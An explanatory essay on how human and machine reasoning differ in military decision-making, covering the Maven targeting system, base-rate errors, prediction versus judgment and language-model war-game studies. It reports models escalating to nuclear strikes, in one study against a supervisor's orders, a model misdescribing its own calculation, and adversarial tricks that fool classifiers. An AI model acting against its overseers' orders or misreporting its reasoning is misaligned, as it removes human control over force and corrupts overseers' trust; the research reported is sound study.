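# The cognitive gap between human and machine reasoning in military decisions

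## What the cognitive gap is and where it enters military decisions

The cognitive gap is the difference between how people and machines reach a conclusion, together with the difficulty each has in checking the other's. Armed forces now use software to find targets, draft plans and summarise intelligence, and the gap enters military decisions when officers and analysts act on the results. For example, an image-recognition program might mark a shape in a drone video as a missile launcher because its pixels resemble patterns that carried that label in the training data. An analyst looking at the same frame may consider the road the vehicle is on, the time of day, and what the nearest enemy unit did last week. If they disagree, the analyst has little way of checking why the program chose its label, and the program has no access to the analyst's reasoning.

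When a machine uses a different method from a person, the difference does no harm if the result is easy to check. An artillery computer calculates where to point a gun in a way that no gunner would, but nobody minds because observers can see where the shell lands. A prediction that a particular building houses a command post is harder to check, and the people who act on it may not learn for weeks, if at all, whether it was true.

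Writers use the phrase "cognitive gap" loosely, and it has no agreed origin. Several related ideas partly overlap with it. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Peter Layton writes of a "shared cognition" between people and software. He considers machine reasoning so different from human reasoning that a team of both counts as a new actor in war. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI redistributes thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes a narrower "temporal gap". Human institutions observe and decide more slowly than events move, a problem that a faster staff could solve without understanding its software any better.

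Layton and Pfaff both imply that a more accurate model would not be enough, but they would probably spend a defence ministry's money differently. Layton wants designers to choose deliberately how much weight to give the machine's contribution in each kind of decision. Pfaff wants to measure whether people and software together make the battlefield easier to understand, support sound reasoning under uncertainty and improve decisions through feedback.

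### Reasoning, reliance and organisation

A bad decision can begin in any of three layers. Reasoning is how a person or a program gets from evidence to a conclusion. Reliance is how people treat the machine's advice. Organisation covers the input data, the time for review and the authority to call a halt, all of which the institution supplies.

If the launcher was really a water tanker and a strike destroyed it, the mistake could have happened in several ways. The model may have confused the two shapes. It may have given the label a low confidence score, which an analyst used to seeing it get things right did not read. Or the analyst may have had doubts, but only forty seconds to resolve them and no power to hold the strike. The wreck would look the same in each case, but more training images would fix only the confusion of shapes. They would not help an analyst who had no authority to object.

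Organisation is the easiest of the three to overlook. The sociologist Anthony King complains in his book *AI, Automation, and War* that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored how armed forces organise themselves around it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* quotes this passage and gives the example of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which it links to an out-of-date intelligence record. The layers also affect one another, since an analyst with less time will rely more on the machine. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accordingly groups organisational bias with the biases of individual users and treats the person and the machine as a single system.

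### From a commander's request to a strike

In the targeting cycle, a military finds, checks, approves, strikes and assesses a target. Defense One reports that Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* divides the American planning process into six steps.

The process begins when a commander asks for options for a scenario such as the first night of a campaign against an enemy's missile force. An intelligence directorate then uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Software does much of the sorting. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, go through more footage than any staff could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes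 how the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting software, Maven Smart System, shows each possible target in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for confirming or rejecting the labels.

Next a weaponeer, a specialist in the effects of munitions, matches targets with the weapons available. An algorithm in Maven then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing one. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations directorate turns the plan into air tasking orders, which tell operational units what to fly against and when. After the strike, Maven helps the staff assess the damage.

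The Defense Department's public demonstrations show a faster process, in which a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the assets nearby, orders the strike and watches the result, all from one interface.

People make decisions at several points in both versions, but each person works from what the previous step passed on. By the time the lawyer sees the launcher, it is a database entry, several steps removed from the pixels its label was based on. Omissions are worse than wrong labels, because an analyst can reject a wrong yellow box, but an object the model failed to mark may never get a human review.

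A staff's planning process is broader, since it settles what a force is trying to do before anyone picks a target. In the US Army's version, officers receive a mission, analyse it, and develop several alternative plans, called courses of action. They play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results and recommend one to the commander. The commander chooses, and the staff writes the orders.

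Software has also begun to draft plans and make predictions in this process. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Mande and Allen also describe a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, the company that builds Maven, in which an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and starts carrying out parts of one from the same window. The scenario was fictional, and the demonstration showed planned features. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was describing an expansion of Maven into force disposition, modelling and simulation. The commander still chooses the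 plan, but software that drafts the options can limit which ones the commander considers.

Officers often discuss such decisions in terms of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. In this loop, each side in a fight repeatedly takes in information, interprets it in the light of experience and expectation, makes a choice and acts on it. The side that completes the loop faster, without misreading what it sees, can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed. Computer vision mostly speeds up observing. A language model that summarises reports or suggests what the enemy intends also affects orienting, where a mistake is harder to notice because it affects how people interpret everything that follows.

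### Advice, autonomy and the loop

A decision-support system, such as Maven, gives a person information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over an area, picks out a radar by itself and dives on it.

Military writers also classify systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone supervising the individual action. According to Defense One's summary, US policy still requires humans to select all targets, so strikes planned with Maven have a human in the loop.

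These labels identify who gives the approval but not how much of the thinking that person did. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AI pushes sensing, targeting and "elements of judgment" deeper into the system without replacing human decisions outright. At best, this gives people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. In a worse case, they approve conclusions they can no longer judge. The cognitive gap is therefore at least as much a problem for decision support as for autonomous weapons, although autonomous weapons get more public debate.

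Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and machines depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Some specialists use the term more narrowly. A policy guide republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) reserves "human-machine collaboration" for cognitive tasks, especially decision-making, and uses "teaming" for carrying out a wider range of work. Layton also uses "teaming" for decision support, and this broader sense is more convenient.

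Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that should have been followed. The same officer can show both in a week, for instance by accepting a run of correct labels without checking them and then, after one bad miss, ignoring the next ten. Calibrated trust means relying on a system according to how often it is right in the kind of case at hand. This is hard mainly because accuracy varies with conditions. A model that finds tanks reliably in open desert may do poorly with tanks under snow, and a single accuracy figure for both would give an analyst looking at a snowfield too much confidence.

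### The Maven Smart System

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, initially by helping analysts review drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-integration company, joined the project soon afterwards. The Marine Corps describes today's system as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belong to the Defense Department and a platform that is commercial software.

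Maven uses much more than video. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, lists satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Maven puts all of this on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The change has let much smaller staffs do the same targeting work, but it may also make the source of information easier to forget, because an officer now sees an icon on a map instead of having to fetch a printout from another terminal.

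Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities for Maven. Four relate directly to combat: managing the picture of the battlefield, managing targets, planning and executing operations with AI, and detecting objects by computer vision. The other two are generative AI and machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Defense One summarizes Maven's main functions in a strike as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage.

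The generative part rests on large language models, programs that produce text after training on large amounts of it. Palantir connects them to Maven through software that lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, work with assistants that can access the organisation's own information, and build new functions without writing code. Accounts differ on how much this adds to targeting. Defense One, writing in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, judged that Anthropic's model Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface that did not itself recommend targets. Batir gives the models a larger role, saying they can absorb thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. The two accounts are compatible, but "interface" understates the models' influence, because a model that condenses a thousand detections into a paragraph affects which of them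 an analyst will look at, even if it never recommends a target. Language models also make answers harder to check. They can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it, as CSET warns, so the explanation on the screen may not be the reason for the answer.

The models in use changed during 2026. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael is a party to the dispute,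 and speed and popularity are poor guides to accuracy. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The switch complicates calibrated trust, because whatever analysts had learned about where Claude tended to go wrong may not hold for its replacements.

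James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war in Iran. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport) now has the system, as do NATO allies. Since 1 October, authorised Marines at every level of the units the Corps has listed have been able to get accounts. In November, the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

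Most of those accounts may have nothing to do with choosing targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes Maven's spread into logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, and Stanley said the war had shown the need for a better view of the munitions stock. The cognitive gap exists in that work too, but a wrong missile count is easier to catch than a wrong label on a building because someone can check the depot.

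## How people and machines reach conclusions about a battlefield

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders to learn how they chose between options under time pressure. The US Army paid for the research because its own officers had to make decisions under similar pressure. Most of the commanders told Klein that they had not chosen between options. They recognised what kind of fire it was and started giving orders. Klein built his recognition-primed decision model on these interviews, and he and his colleagues later found the same pattern among tank platoon leaders and naval officers.

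### How an experienced commander decides

Suppose a battalion commander learns that an enemy column has halted two kilometres short of a river. She picks out a few cues, such as the halt itself and the engineers' vehicles near the front. They match preparation for a crossing, a kind of situation she knows from exercises and earlier fights. The match gives her an expectation (bridging equipment should arrive within the hour), a goal (delay the crossing) and a usual response (shell the approach road).

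She then imagines carrying out the response. If it works, she gives the order. If she finds a snag, such as her own scouts lying beside the road, she adjusts the plan or considers the next response that comes to mind. She takes the first workable plan without ranking a full list. If no bridging equipment turns up, she has reason to think she misread the situation, and she re-examines the cues. The official planning process, with its several courses of action, is nearly the opposite.

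People often recognize a situation quickly without being able to say how. Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes how Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester in the 1991 Gulf War, saw a radar contact coming off the Kuwaiti coast and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, although American aircraft had been flying the same route at similar speeds. He had the ship shoot it down, and he was right. Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate, but the radar recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's explanation was that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it emerged from the radar clutter farther from the coast than usual, and Riley perceived this difference as speed.

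The same kind of thinking can go badly wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them while the ship's data showed it climbing.

### How a classifier labels an object

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to combinations such as a wheel or a long tube on a flat bed. The classifier learns these patterns during training rather than from handwritten rules. It predicts labels for many thousands of images that people have already labelled, and an algorithm measures each error and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights,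 to reduce the error.

The last layer produces a raw score for every label the program can give. In the most common design, a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$ and $p_i$ is its share. If "launcher" scores 4, "tanker lorry" 2 and "bus" 1, the shares are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The software draws a box on the analyst's screen if the largest share passes a threshold somebody has chosen.

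The 84 percent is a share of a total that the program divides among only the labels it has. If the object is a crane and the program has no label for cranes, the shares still add up to 100 percent, and "launcher" may well get the largest share.

### How a language model produces an assessment

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. When an analyst gives it thirty reports about an enemy brigade and asks what the brigade will do next, the model converts the reports and the question into numbers. In each of its many layers, it mixes information between tokens, so that the calculation for "it" in one sentence can draw on "the brigade" in an earlier one. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A one-page assessment takes several hundred repetitions.

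Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then adjust it using human ratings of its answers and problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, in which they may list hypotheses, look for reports that contradict them and revise their reasoning. "Autocomplete" accurately describes the output step but is a poor guide to what the whole program can do.

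A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to words. If its assessment reads "the brigade will probably attack on Thursday", the model selected the token "probably" over alternatives such as "possibly". It may have done so without separately calculating that the chance of an attack was, say, 70 percent.

### Evidence, novelty, confidence and explanation

The classifier has only pixels. The language model has only written material, which consists of the thirty reports and whatever it retained from training. The commander can also use the hesitation in a subordinate's voice, or her memory of how this particular enemy behaved last spring. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, emphasizes this difference and concentrates on the orienting step of Boyd's loop, which also affects what a person notices. Johnson argues that orientation gives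 people at least "a sporting chance" of sound judgment in the confusion of war. But the Vincennes crew also had orientation, since they were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack.

Both people and machines struggle with new situations. A commander has expectations that events can contradict, while a classifier has nothing comparable unless engineers add a separate test for unfamiliar images. But people often explain the contradiction away. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, points out that intelligence staffs reason both deductively, from an enemy's doctrine, and inductively, from its recent operations. Both methods rely on the past, so neither can show when an enemy will do something unconventional. His examples include Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022, which surprised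 human analysts.

A classifier's confidence is easier to check than a commander's. An engineer can collect every detection scored near 84 percent, count how many were right, and correct the scores if they run too high. Few commanders keep such a record of their own hunches. Engineers can test a language model the same way if they have it state probabilities and then compare these with the outcomes, but words like "likely" and "assessed" are hard to score. The results of all these checks hold only for the conditions tested.

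The explanations that people and language models give are weak evidence of how they reached their conclusions. The acceleration Riley cited did not exist. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the calculations of one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used. A plain classifier produces no explanation, though engineers can map the pixels that most affected its score.

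An analyst can still treat a model's explanation as an argument and check whether the reports it cites exist and support the conclusion. This tests the conclusion but doesn't show how the model reached it.

### What "95 percent accurate" tells an operator

Even an honest and well-measured accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and the rest are lorries, buses, farm machines and sheds. A classifier flags 95 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. (The figures are invented and the arithmetic is general.)

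| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 95 + 9,405 = 9,500 objects out of 10,000, so "95 percent accurate" is true. An operator who knows only that figure will naturally take it to mean that a flagged object has a 95 percent chance of being military. He would expect about 30 of the 590 alarms to be false. In fact 495 are, and the chance that any one alarm is right is 95 divided by 590, or about 16 percent. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

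$$P(\text{military} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

The operator has confused the chance that the program flags a military object with the chance that a flagged object is military. The second also depends on the base rate, the share of military objects among everything the camera passes over. Here the base rate is 1 percent, and false alarms from the 9,900 harmless objects far outnumber the correct flags. Because so few of the objects are military, a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on the same footage.

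If the camera turns to an assembly area where half the objects are military, the same classifier with the same error rates gives 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are right. An analyst who spent a month watching the assembly area would reasonably come to trust the alarms, but that level of trust would be too high if he then moved to a market town.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If an independent sensor with the same error rates examines the 590 flagged objects, it will flag about 90 of the military ones and 25 of the others, so 78 percent of the objects flagged twice will be military. Independence is hard to achieve, because a second model trained on the same images will tend to make the same mistakes, and so may an analyst who sees the yellow box before looking at the picture.

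Only five of the 9,410 objects the classifier does not flag are military, so a staff deciding where to look first has 94 percent fewer objects to examine. Of the objects it does flag, 16 percent are military, which is a poor rate for choosing what to strike but quite a good one for choosing what to examine. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, calls a good match between a model and the team that uses it "cognitive fit".

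### Prediction and judgment

A probability of 16 percent does not settle whether to fire. The most influential account of this remaining step is by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and matches these to Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand, so it covers recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth.

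The division comes from economics. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a choice between a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state of the world, and a safe one that pays the same in every state. Working out the payoffs is what they call judgment, and in their model it is costly. For a rough military version, let $p$ be the chance that an object is a launcher, $B$ the benefit of destroying a launcher and $H$ the harm of hitting anything else. If holding fire counts as zero, striking is worthwhile only when

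$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If the harm equals the benefit, the commander needs a probability above 50 percent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, she needs 90. An alarm with a 16 percent chance of being right would justify a strike only if the benefit were more than five times the harm, as it might be for a warship with a possible missile seconds away. Better software can improve $p$, but somebody has to decide on $B$ and $H$. (Holding fire is rarely as safe as the model assumes, since a launcher that survives may launch.)

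When a good becomes cheap, the goods that people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheap prediction will raise the demand for judgment in the same way. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that good data are the other thing prediction needs, and that war may supply neither. They sort military tasks accordingly:

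| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The top right-hand cell is the most troublesome because the task looks ready for automation. The goal is clear (hit launchers, spare everything else), but the data are too limited to achieve it.

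On this account, if a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, one judgment can cover thousands of cases, and authority moves up the ranks. Otherwise, each prediction needs a fresh judgment from whoever receives it, who may be as junior as a corporal. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while others, such as diabetes or depression, require the doctor and patient to weigh many considerations.

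Johnson expects the line between prediction and value judgment to blur into a continuum, and language models have made that more likely. A summary that opens with "the most serious threat is the battery at the crossroads" both predicts that a battery is there and judges how much it matters. Older software also mixes the two. When Maven ranks aircraft for a strike, it uses criteria that somebody has already chosen. The distinction is still useful to an officer reading such output, who can ask which words describe what is probably there and which describe what matters.

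Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote in 2020 that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. This has become a weaker reason for keeping judgment with people, because a language model can now explain at length why a hospital matters. A better reason is that the values behind these judgments belong to a government and its citizens, and even a program that can describe those values well has no standing to set them.

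### The argument from abduction

A more radical objection is that machines cannot do even the reasoning part. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that command requires abduction, that machine learning performs only induction, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction. They got the initial idea from Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*.

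Deduction establishes what must be true if the premises are true. If every launcher of a certain type travels with a loading vehicle, and this launcher is of that type, there must be a loading vehicle somewhere. Induction generalises from cases, so an analyst who has seen forty launchers move at night expects the next one to do the same. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. If the enemy's radios have gone quiet, a field hospital has moved forward and the ferries have stopped taking civilians, an officer might conclude that an attack is coming because that would explain all three facts. She does not derive this conclusion from a rule or a count of past cases.

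Hunter and Bowen are surely right that command needs this kind of reasoning. The commander at the river uses it whenever an expectation fails and she has to interpret the cues differently. The problem is their claim that machines lack it, which they made about the machine learning of 2023 but meant to be permanent.

Medical diagnosis is a fair test of machine reasoning because a doctor has to find the condition that best explains a set of symptoms. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. Most medical AI takes in all the findings at once and returns a diagnosis, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO first decides what to ask the patient, then orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of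 Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes one of the cases, a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

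MAI-DxO performs what would ordinarily be called abduction by having one underlying model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests to tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for consistency. The researchers found that models working alone sometimes stuck to their first guess, as human diagnosticians also do, and the third role exists to counter this. A good military staff appoints someone to play the enemy for the same reason.

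The comparison has limits. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* (“Better than a doctor”), reports TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. These limits matter for whether a hospital should buy the system, but they lend little support to the claim that a machine cannot infer the best explanation, since even a single case like the scurvy patient counts against that claim.

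A defender of Hunter and Bowen could answer that scurvy was already in the textbooks, so the system chose among known explanations, while a great general thinks of a new one. Mathematics is a closer test of that ability. A finished proof is a chain of deductions, but finding one requires guessing which intermediate claims might be true and inventing constructions to prove them. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

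No model could have retrieved these proofs, because they did not yet exist. Mathematicians had looked for some of them for generations. It is hard to see how a program that could only extend old patterns to similar cases would have found them. I suspect many computer scientists would say the original argument wrongly assumes that a trained program reasons the same way its training works. Training generalises from examples, but it may produce a program that forms and tests hypotheses.

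The Riemann proof is also the clearest example so far of a gap between human and machine reasoning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day, and every step was valid. No human has read the whole proof, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), which quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

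De Toffoli and Duede conclude that such a result falls short of a proof, because a proof should give people understanding. They also concede that human mathematicians' proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. But the theorem is still proved, and people can rely on it without understanding it because the checker is trustworthy. Experts can sometimes supply the understanding later, as they have already done for an AI proof of a related result, described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A commander who receives the assessment "they will attack on Thursday" has no such checker, and before Thursday she can test it only by judging whether the reasoning makes sense to her.

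### Enemies, feedback and aims

Hunter and Bowen's case therefore fails as a claim about logic, but other arguments support much of their pessimism about command. The most obvious is that an enemy, unlike a prime number or a disease, can hide and can study the methods used to find it. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". An enemy can also corrupt a model's training data.

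*Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) gives two examples from research on fooling image recognition. A few strips of tape made a driverless car misread a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, and some paint led an algorithm to label a toy turtle a rifle. Today's models are much better, but people have still beaten very strong programs by searching for blind spots. Hunter and Bowen cite an amateur who defeated a leading Go program in 2023. Using a plan that another computer program had helped find, he slowly encircled the machine's stones in a way that a human opponent would have noticed.

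People are easy to deceive too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German intelligence that the main invasion would come at Calais. But two human analysts may fall for different tricks, while every copy of a model has the same blind spot. An enemy who obtains a copy can also practise deceiving it in private.

Hughes traces the difficulty to how people and machines read intentions. He argues that a person asks why someone with a mind like her own would do such a thing, while a neural network looks for statistical correlations. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, gives reasons not to overstate the importance of this difference. Very simple programs can compete and cooperate without any model of another mind, and in simple settings elaborate reasoning about what the other side thinks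 can make predictions worse. In his model, which is theoretical and untested, such reasoning is worthwhile only where the two sides know different things, and it becomes more worthwhile as the conflict grows more complex. War meets both conditions. But Gurney also notes that people estimate an opponent's sophistication by starting from their own, so a commander who asks what she would do in the enemy's place may confidently predict her own behavior rather than the enemy's.

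Scarce feedback is a less dramatic problem than deception but probably harder to solve. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and each of Microsoft's cases came with a known diagnosis, so developers can train and test a model on such problems as often as they like. They can't rerun a military campaign, and records of past strikes may be wrong about what was hit.

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in a 2009 paper that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get good feedback on their decisions. Fire commanders see many fires and soon find out whether they were right, but a general may command in only one large war, against one enemy, and never learn what the other plan would have done. Where feedback is poor, an officer's feeling of recognizing a situation deserves similar suspicion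 to a model's confidently worded answer.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Gallitelli cites the Vietnam War, in which American forces measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. In a later survey of American generals, only 2 percent considered the body count a valid measure of success. A model trained on those reports would have become very good at predicting a figure that was irrelevant to success.

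People would still disagree about aims even with perfect information. MAI-DxO can reject an expensive test that adds little because its designers decided in advance how to weigh money against certainty. That may be tolerable in a hospital, where most people involved want roughly the same thing, but allies in a war may want different things. If a model correctly predicts that a strike will destroy a headquarters and kill twelve civilians, one government may approve the strike and its partner refuse, even though they agree on the facts. Better prediction does not settle that dispute, and may intensify it by putting a number on the harm each government is willing to accept.

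## How language models and human experts behave in war games

A war game simulates a crisis and the consequences of the players' moves. Armed forces have long used such games to test plans. In recent years, researchers have also had language models play them, mostly to study escalation, meaning how readily a model moves from pressure to force and from conventional to nuclear weapons. These decisions have no established right answers, so researchers compare a model's choices with those of other models, of people, or of the same model given different wording.

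### The experiments of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the study that much of the later work builds on. In each game, a single model played all eight countries of an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, with escalation scores from −2 to 60. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the worst was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback.

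*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalating ones, and that nuclear strikes were rare. It adds that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent this behaviour.

Rivera's study had no human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first advised the president on when the ships should open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had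 to plan a response. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) played 80 games each. Before choosing, each model wrote out an imaginary discussion among six team members.

Overall, the models' choices were similar to the experts' and quite unlike random ones. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. But this count gives every action the same weight, so agreement about raising defence production offsets disagreement about opening fire. GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions, was also more inclined than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. With only 48 human teams, some real differences may also have been too small to detect.

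All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the new weapon more often, though only to pick targets. The simulated discussions were much worse than the choices. The officers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. A staff that asked one of these models to play a dissenting officer would probably have got little dissent. Later systems can do better, as the medical program with a built-in sceptic did.

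### Nuclear crises between newer models

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

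Nuclear threats were almost universal. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, and opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a rule that simulates accidents escalated it to all-out war.

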